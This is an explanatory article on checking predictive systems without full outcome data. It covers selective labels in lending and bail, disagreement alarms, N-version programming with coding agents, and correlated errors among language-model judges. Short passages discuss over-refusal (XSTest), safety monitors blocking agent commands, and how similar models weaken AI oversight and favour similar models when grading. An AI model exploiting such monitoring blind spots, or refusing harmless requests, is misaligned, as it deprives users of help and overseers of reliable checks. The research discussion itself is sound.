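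In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) offer a method that also works when nobody assigned cases at random. The auditor states how much cases with missing outcomes might differ from observed cases with the same recorded details, and the method returns the best and worst results consistent with that assumption. They applied it to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, of which only about a third led to a loan. Some of the other applicants turned down an offer, perhaps because they had found a better one elsewhere.

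Among the loans that the bank made, the typical error of a credit score was 0.143. If the other applicants might be up to twice as likely to default as similar borrowers, the error for all applicants lies between 0.138 and 0.182. (The paper calls these figures mean square errors, but they look like the square roots of such errors. Only 2% of the loans defaulted, so a forecast of 2% for everyone would have a mean square error of about 0.02, and its square root is 0.14.)

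The score was also less accurate for borrowers with below-average incomes, with an error of 0.169 against 0.136. Rambachan and colleagues calculated that this gap could disappear only if applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. A loan officer may be able to judge whether that is plausible even if they can't predict any single default. In separate work on New York City's bail decisions, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

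Sometimes an auditor can prove that an algorithm needs replacing without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. Suppose a bank approved 90 of 100 similar applicants and 80 repaid. The ten it refused might or might not have repaid, so between 80 and 90 of the 100 would have repaid if approved. An algorithm that refuses all 100 is therefore wrong about at least 80 of them. The difficulty is correcting such mistakes without making the algorithm less fair. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give a test for whether an existing yes-or-no algorithm could achieve one of the best possible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. If it could not, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

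They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how close the two groups' approval rates are. An auditor can calculate approval rates without seeing any outcomes, which makes the problem easier. The result could matter in American employment law, under which a hiring procedure that disadvantages one group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. The authors have not yet published applications to real data.

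### Approving some refused cases at random

A lender can also approve a few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see whether they repay. The lender from the previous section earns $200 when a borrower repays and loses $300 when one defaults, so it needs a repayment rate of 60% to break even. It refuses 10,000 people, then picks 200 of them by lottery and lends to them anyway. If 90 repay, the estimated repayment rate among the refused is 45%, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 52%. The refusals were right on average, and learning this cost 110 × $300 − 90 × $200 = $15,000. Some of the refused may still have been good risks, and the lender could look for them by drawing more of the 200 from people just below its threshold.

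The lottery matters because a loan officer who chose the 200 would pick the most promising, and the selection problem would return.

The lender loses money, and the 110 people who default may end up with damaged credit records and debts that a refusal would have spared them. In bail, extra releases may harm victims of crime, who never agreed to take part. A court would at least not need to jail anyone at random, since the missing outcomes are those of people in jail and extra releases are enough to reveal them. It could also exclude defendants accused of serious violence from the extra releases, but it would then learn nothing about them.

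Courts already treat similar people differently, as some will object a lottery does, and they learn little from it. In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants and the strictest fifth released 60.6%, and which judge a defendant got depended largely on who was working that day.

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that such inconsistency can be useful. When recruiters are inconsistent, they sometimes accept a kind of applicant they usually reject, and an algorithm can learn from how those people perform. If recruiters always reject that kind of applicant, an algorithm trained on the records will repeat the recruiters' bias or make it worse. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests treating a decision as the correct answer when human deciders all agree on it and there is reason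 to think it reflects expertise. This can teach an algorithm what the experts know, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make.

### Refused requests and blocked actions

Safety measures for language models hide outcomes in a similar way. When a model refuses a question about toxic chemicals, its developer doesn't see whether the user wanted to poison someone or store cleaning products safely. When a monitoring program blocks an AI agent's command, nobody sees what the command would have done. Harm from commands the monitor allowed can reveal its false negatives, but its false positives stay hidden.

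Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured part of this in *XSTest*. They asked models 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). The test counts needless refusals, but it relies on the researchers' view of which questions are harmless. It doesn't measure what real users would have done with the answers they were refused.

Blocked actions can be easier to study than jailed defendants. A developer can often run a blocked command in an isolated copy of the computer and see whether it deletes anything important. This works less well for an email, because its effects depend on how the recipient responds.

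Random sampling helps here too. If an AI judge chooses which cases people review and then learns from their reviews, it may get better at the cases it finds hard but worse at others that nobody checks. The AGI Company's *Self improvement* recommends adding randomly chosen cases for this reason. But a human review of a refused request is only an opinion. To see the outcome, a developer would have to let some of these requests through, which may be acceptable for a question about cleaning products but not for one about making a nerve agent.

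## When does disagreement between systems expose an error?

A second system's answer, like a human reviewer's, is only an opinion. But if it conflicts with the first system's answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong, even if nobody ever sees the outcome.

### What disagreement proves on its own

Suppose two systems answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 30 of them. Exactly one system is wrong on each of those 30, so they have made 30 errors between them, and at least one system has made 15 or more. On the other 70 questions, they are either both right or both wrong, and each question they both get wrong adds two errors to the total.

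The disagreements alone don't show which system is worse, because the 30 errors could be split evenly or could all belong to one system. But if a checker knows that the first system made at most five errors, the second must have made at least 25. On questions with more than two possible answers, both systems may be wrong when they disagree, but the minimum of 30 errors still holds.

Sometimes it is enough to know that one of two systems is wrong, without knowing which. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two safety systems of the time that each compared the outputs of two separately written programs. One controlled the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310. If the outputs differed by more than a set amount, it disconnected itself, and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. The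 other controlled railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden, and turned them red if the programs disagreed. A bail court has no such safe default, since jail and release can both be mistakes.

### Logical alarms

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes an alarm for detecting when systems fall short of a chosen standard of accuracy. It needs neither the right answers nor any understanding of the questions. For every possible split of the right answers between yes and no, it checks whether all the systems could meet the standard, given their answers. If no split allows this, at least one system fails the standard.

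Two judges each classify 100 cases. We want each judge to recognise more than half of the true yeses and more than half of the true noes. The first says yes 80 times, and the second 15 times.

- If there are 30 or more true yeses, the second judge has recognised at most 15 of them, which is not more than half.
- If there are fewer than 30, there are more than 70 true noes. The first judge said no only 20 times, so it has recognised fewer than half of those.

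At least one judge therefore fails, whatever the right answers are. The alarm doesn't show which one, because that depends on how many of the right answers are yes, which is unknown.

Corrada-Emmanuel tried the alarm on 25 pairs of chatbot answers from a benchmark called MT-Bench. The graders were GPT-4 and the combined vote of the benchmark's creators. For each pair, each grader chose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. According to a second paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), none of the 351 ways to divide the 25 correct verdicts among these options would make both graders right more than 46% of the time on every kind of verdict. When Corrada-Emmanuel compared the graders with a vote of human experts, one grader had recognised only one of the seven ties, or 14%, far below the 46% limit that the alarm could prove.

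This version of the alarm uses only each grader's totals. Comparing the answers case by case can reveal more. Two graders who each say yes to 50 of 100 cases have identical totals, but they may disagree on every case. If they do, at least one of them is wrong on 50 or more cases.

Corrada-Emmanuel compares the method to a smoke alarm, which gives a warning but doesn't find the cause. The alarm goes off when no answer key would let all the systems meet the standard. If every question has a right answer, this means at least one system has fallen short, so there are no false alarms. If some questions have no right answer, the alarm doesn't prove that any system has fallen short. That is a real possibility for MT-Bench, where human experts agree with each other only about 80% of the time. The alarm also doesn't go off when all the systems make the same mistakes.

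### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A checker can estimate each system's accuracy only by assuming something about how the systems err. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating doctors' accuracy from their judgements of the same medical charts, without knowing which judgements were right. A simple version has three judges who give yes-or-no answers.

Judges A and B agree on 74% of cases, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Assume that each judge errs equally often whether the right answer is yes or no. Assume also that their errors are independent, so that an error by one judge makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. Two judges with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong:

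agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

It helps to rescale each accuracy so that 0 means no better than a coin toss and 1 means perfect. For judge A, the rescaled figure is a = 2p − 1, and b and c are the same for the other two judges. The formula then becomes much simpler:

2 × agreement − 1 = ab

The three agreement rates give ab = 0.48, ac = 0.32 and bc = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only a:

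a² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So a = 0.8, which makes b = 0.6 and c = 0.4. Converted back, these values mean the judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

But a = −0.8 fits the figures equally well, and would make the judges right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, point out that even when errors are independent, two solutions remain possible, so somebody has to choose between them. We can usually reasonably assume that the judges do better than chance, but we can't confirm this from the answers alone.

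Once the checker has the accuracies, a disagreement becomes more informative:

| Judge who disagrees with the other two | Share of all cases | Chance that the other two are right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 51% |
| B | 15% | 84% |
| C | 23% | 94% |

C is probably wrong when outvoted, but A is right in almost half the cases where it is outvoted, because it is much more accurate than the others. A checker who treated the majority's answer as correct would estimate the accuracy of A, B and C at 89%, 85% and 77%, which is too high for B and C.

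Dawid and Skene's full method also lets error rates depend on the right answer, since a doctor may miss an illness more often than they diagnose one that isn't there. It starts with a rough guess at the right answers and uses it to estimate each judge's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. *AGORA* (2026) examines how the method works when language models grade the quality of answers. The method sorts answers into a fixed number of classes, and if quality varies continuously, this simplification causes errors that collecting more answers can't remove.

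The assumption of independence is a bigger concern. If three judges make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, so ab, ac and bc all equal 1. The method then rates all three judges as perfect, even if they are wrong on 40% of cases.

Shared mistakes also distort the estimates. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. All three get the same ten questions in every 100 wrong, and each makes ten more errors, independently, on the other 90. Any two judges then agree about 82% of the time, and the method estimates their accuracy at about 90%, which misses half their errors. Language models often share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten language models acting as judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

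### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers relied on independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If three versions fail rarely and independently, two of them will almost never fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested this with students at universities in Virginia and California. The students worked separately and wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

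Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, we would expect only about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed at once on two of the 1,255 inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they gave different results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. In the researchers' first analysis, every mistake that several programs shared appeared at both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. The researchers suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same error.

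Supporters of N-version programming objected that a better development process would have prevented the shared failures. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown this. A NASA study of 20 programs, written with a process close to the one the critics recommended, had found that failures were not independent.

Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and the average three-program vote failed on about 40. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, the average vote would have failed on about one input per million if the programs had failed independently.

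### The same experiment with coding agents

Hiring several teams of programmers is expensive, but AI coding agents can now write many versions of a program cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests.

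| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures with three-way voting | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs also failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting reduced their average failures by about two-thirds, compared with about 94% for the students' programs.

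Even this gain is due in large part to one very bad program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for 218 of the average of 387. Its failures mostly disappeared when two better programs could outvote it.

Voting helped much less with a mistake that many programs shared. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The faulty programs calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For example, three points almost in a line fit inside a circle about as wide as the distance between the outer two, but the circle through all three is far larger. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and caused failures on 419 inputs. When two programs in a group of three had made it, they outvoted the third even if it was right, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

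Looking for disagreement would have worked better here than voting. Whenever a program failed, the 27 faultless programs gave a different output from the failing one, so comparing all 48 outputs would have flagged every failure in the experiment. An engineer could then have reread the rule about circles. A vote among three programs hides the disagreement by discarding the minority's answer.

Using only OpenAI's Codex would also have worked, since none of its programs that passed the initial tests ever failed. But Ron and colleagues knew this only because they had a reference program to compare the outputs with.

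*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader test, in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, or 44% of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

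### When a model disagrees with itself

Anyone with access to only one language model can ask it the same question several times, since its answers often vary. The difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of words with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by sorting ten answers into groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group:

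semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. In one of the researchers' examples, a model sometimes named the correct target of a cancer drug and sometimes a similar but wrong one. If six answers named one target and four named the other, the semantic entropy would be −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) ≈ 0.67, using natural logarithms.

A common measure of how well such warning scores work is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that always ranks wrong answers above right ones has an AUROC of 1. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a measure that treated different wordings as different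 answers.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so it misses errors that a model repeats, which can be common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 attempts at each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

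### Asking a second model

A second model may not share the first model's mistake. It doesn't even have to answer the question. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer and measure how unexpected it finds each token, which is a word or part of a word. Language models work by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens, so these figures are easy to obtain. If the second model gives the answer's tokens probabilities p₁ to p_T, the cross-model perplexity is

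exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

If the second model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 to the tokens of a two-token answer, the answer's perplexity is about 1.1. If it assigns 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. A high perplexity means that the second model would have been unlikely to write that answer.

In one example, the model Llama-3-8B answered with high confidence that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability, which correctly signalled an error, since the year was 1941. Llama's own uncertainty could not have revealed the error, because it measures how much probability the model gives its answer relative to the alternatives, and a model that has learned a false date may give it as much probability as a true one.

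On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. In one pair of models, average cross-model perplexity was 154 times as high when only the first model was wrong as when both were right, while the first model's own uncertainty hardly changed. All seven models in the study were small, with at most eight billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the best current models.

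A second model also helps because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, independently of each other, so both are wrong on 4% of questions. If the questions are yes-or-no, the models give the same wrong answer on all of that 4%, and comparing them doesn't reveal those errors. If each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, they give the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of questions.

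In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from several models and compared their meanings. Among the answers that a model repeated most consistently, the wrong ones differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did. Adding this difference to a measure of GPT-4o's own inconsistency raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 on a set of short factual questions. The method worked poorly for summaries, because two models can summarise an article differently and both be right.

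Cross-model perplexity has a similar weakness, since the second model may assign a low probability to a correct answer only because of its wording. Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers partly avoids this problem. On school-level arithmetic problems, Gorbett and Jana found that this direct comparison had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.62 for perplexity. The comparison takes more computation, because the second model has to write a full answer.

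Gorbett and Jana tested only pairs in which the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so their results don't show how well a weaker model could check a stronger one. A second model of nearly equal accuracy was sometimes, but not always, enough. Qwen and Mistral-7B were almost equally accurate on trivia questions, but when Qwen checked Mistral's answers, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than random scores. Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85 on the same questions. Gorbett and Jana attribute Qwen's poor result to similar gaps in the two models' knowledge.

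Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In a small additional test, Ding found that two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would explain.

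## How much does agreement between systems prove?

A false agreement occurs when two systems accept the same false claim, so that comparing their answers raises no alarm.

### The formula for false agreement

Suppose that, out of many false claims, one system wrongly accepts a share p₁ and another accepts a share p₂. If their errors are independent, both systems accept a share p₁p₂. But a claim that misleads one system often misleads the other too. The error correlation ρ measures this tendency, and is 0 when the errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate of false agreement as

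p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For error rates of 10% and 5%, p₁p₂ is 0.5% and the square root is about 0.065:

| Error correlation | False agreement | Share of the better system's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

The last row is the worst case. False agreement can't be higher than 5%, because the better system accepts only 5% of the false claims. The correlation can't exceed 0.69, because the weaker system also makes errors that the better one doesn't. The error rates are the same in every row, so testing each system's accuracy separately can't show how well one would check the other.

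How much agreement proves also depends on how many of the claims are false to begin with. Suppose both systems accept every true claim and the same 2.5% of the false ones. If 500 of 1,000 claims are true, both systems accept those 500 and about 12 false ones, so about 2% of the claims they both accept are false. If only 100 are true, they both accept those 100 and about 22 false ones, and the share rises to 18%.

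### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for wrong answers chosen at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

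Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A question can have one especially tempting wrong answer. Its answer key can also be wrong, and then models that answer correctly appear to share an error. Ding mentions a science question whose answer key lists B, although all four models answered D.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models' answers are, correcting for accuracy because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. For questions with more options, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a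 disagreement, and it can also use the probabilities that models assign to each option.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. Both studies used models that are now old, so the trend may have changed since.

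Models can share fewer errors even when their errors are more strongly correlated. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.2, and their successors each accept 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. The share of false claims that both models accept falls from 7.2% to 3.1%. But the share of each model's errors that can be caught by comparing it with the other also falls, from 64% to 38%.

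Similarity also affects how models grade each other. When Goel and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as a judge, it marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers could check against known answers. It scored 51%, and the small Qwen scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the models' accuracy.

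In hiring, similar judgements can lead every company to reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every company ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but 20 rejections from similar models are much weaker evidence that someone is unsuitable than 20 independent rejections would be.

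### Nine judges, about two votes

Developers often have several models vote on whether an answer is good. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would carry the same information as the panel. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

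n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

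All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. The other 29 were unanimous mistakes, and independent judges would probably have made none. On another 22 pairs every judge was wrong, but they split between the two wrong answers, so a checker could have seen that they disagreed.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although nobody could have identified that judge without an answer key. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or combining them with Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the estimate for independent judges.

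The study counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be reasonable minority opinions, but that doesn't seem to explain the result. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test with fixed answers. Asking the models to reason before answering the original questions made their errors more alike and lowered the figure from 2.18 to 1.94.

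### A panel that beat its best member

A panel with a small effective number of votes can still be more accurate than its best member. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models checked whether product descriptions supported particular details, such as a laptop stand being silver. Each model used three prompts, making 21 judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) ≈ 2.6 independent votes. Yet the majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

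This doesn't contradict the formula, which compares a panel with independent judges, not with its own best member. But the scoring somewhat favored the panel. The researchers had generated the descriptions by computer, so each came with an intended label. When the panel's majority agreed with that label, the researchers accepted the label as correct without review. This happened in 88.9% of cases, so the panel automatically counted as right in all of those.

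To estimate how many errors this hid, an expert reviewed 400 of the accepted cases and rejected the panel's answer in 12. Scarinci and colleagues calculate from this that about 2.1% of all cases contain an undetected error. The panel's lead over the best judge would disappear if that judge had been right in about three-quarters of those cases and agreed with the panel in the rest. That seems unlikely, but the true lead could well be smaller than three points.

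The expert found no errors in the 100 unanimous cases, compared with 90.9% accuracy in Kohli's study. But those 100 cases had also passed a further check, since the panel's answer matched the intended label. And even with no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that voting among one model's repeated answers can better indicate which answers to trust, but voting among models with less similar errors can be more accurate, because repeated attempts by one model reproduce the same mistakes.

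### The answer depends on what the votes are for

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, show that one panel can have several effective sizes. Suppose 60% of people choose the first answer to a question, 30% the second and 10% the third. A judge that picks the second answer and one that picks the third are both wrong if the majority's answer is the only right one. But they depart from the majority in different directions, and a researcher who wants to know how people's opinions vary would care about the difference. The researchers compared 32 models with 100 human answers per question on three sets of language questions:

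| What the researchers measured | What 32 models were worth |
|---|---|
| Whether each model matched the majority's answer | 2.0–2.2 independent votes |
| How closely the panel's answers matched the percentages of people choosing each answer | 2.3–3.8 people |
| How varied the models' departures from those percentages were | 4.2–6.5 people |

A checker looking for errors on questions with one right answer should therefore use the smallest figures. Larger figures don't guarantee better answers, because judges can differ from each other in many ways and all still be far from what people think.

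### Proving shared errors without an answer key

So far, every estimate of shared error has needed the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove without the right answers that systems share some errors. They used pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A system that accepts both claims has contradicted itself. If two systems each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs in which this happens is the consistency floor, and the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

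Suppose two systems judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false claim, and in 10 pairs both systems accept the false claim. In six of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the checker can be certain of six false agreements. In the other four, both reject the true claim, and the checker can't tell these "shared flips" from correct answers.

No further analysis of the same answers could prove more errors. If both systems accept one claim and reject the other, their answers would be the same whichever claim was true. For the same reason, the answers can't rule out that the systems are wrong every time they agree. Setting an upper limit on the number of errors requires some knowledge of which claims are true.

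The researchers tested 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. Many answered yes too readily, which makes both false agreements and contradictions more common. The researchers therefore adjusted the probability a model had to assign to yes before it counted as accepting a claim.

Two models agree on a pair of claims when both accept the same one. Three of the datasets tested whether one sentence follows from another, the answers to questions about a passage, and whether film reviews were positive. On these, between 8% and 37% of agreements were false for a typical pair of models, and the consistency floor alone was enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. On simple factual statements, such as comparisons of numbers, fewer than 3% of agreements were false.

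Gorbett and colleagues also tried reading the models' internal activity with probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to tell true claims from false ones. Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. Most of this drop was in the formula's p₁p₂ term, the part that independent errors would produce, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation hardly changed, going from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers, but their errors were no more independent.

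The consistency floor usually caught a smaller share of the probes' false agreements. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which encouraged consistent answers, so more of the probes' shared errors were flips. A low floor can therefore mean either that two systems share few errors or that they rarely contradict themselves.

A reviewer looking for the remaining errors can start with the claims that the probes only just accepted. Among the 10% of agreements with the lowest confidence, 23% were false, compared with 10% of agreements overall. A classifier built to detect false agreements did better with one kind of probe and worse with the other. It also did much worse on unfamiliar datasets, so a reviewer would need correct answers for similar claims before relying on it.

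As with other consistency checks, the guarantee fails if the claims are not related in the required way, for example if both are true. The models in this study also judged fixed claims instead of each other's answers, and their errors may be more alike when one model checks what another has written.

### Mixing model families

A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different developer. Three of the studies measured how much this reduces error correlation:

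| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Scarinci and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The largest difference is in the product study, where judges from the same family were one model given different prompts. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8% accuracy, against 89.9% for one model with three prompts. In Kohli's study, each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

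Even a real reduction in correlation may have little effect on false agreement. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, false agreement was 9.8% between models from the same family and 8.9% between models from different families. With another kind of probe, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. The effect is small because, by the formula, when both systems accept 21% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.30 reduces false agreement by only about one percentage point. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

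It may be better to choose judges by their measured errors than by their developer. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The best replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd of the 32 models in accuracy, but their mistakes differed enough from the other members' to raise the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The researchers chose the panels and measured the improvement on the same questions, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

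### When events surprise every forecaster

Error correlation is harder to interpret for forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had already resolved. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for effective votes, the three models were equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro puts the figure at 1.3 and describes the models as a single oracle with noise.

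All forecasters face the same outcome, so an unexpected event pushes all their errors in the same direction. Suppose each of many events has a 30% chance of happening, and two forecasters estimate that chance with independent mistakes of typically 10 percentage points. When an event happens, both forecasts are about 0.7 too low, and when it doesn't, both are about 0.3 too high. The outcomes contribute 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the variance of each forecaster's errors, and the mistakes contribute 0.1² = 0.01. The error correlation is therefore 0.21 / 0.22 ≈ 0.95, although the mistakes are independent. Without the mistakes, both would be ideal forecasters and the correlation would be 1.

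A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not enough to show that the models share a bias. Spiro contrasts it with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the comparison is fair only if those people were forecasting similar yes-or-no events.

Other results in the study are more informative. The models' Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183, while the Metaculus community scored 0.084, so at least some outcomes were more predictable than the models' errors suggest. But the community could follow the news, while the models received only the question and some background, so part of their shared error may come from lacking the same information. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of a shared bias, although average error doesn't affect the correlation.

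Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, since Spiro used models from around 2025 on questions that had resolved as early as 2019. Removing the 154 most suspicious questions left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

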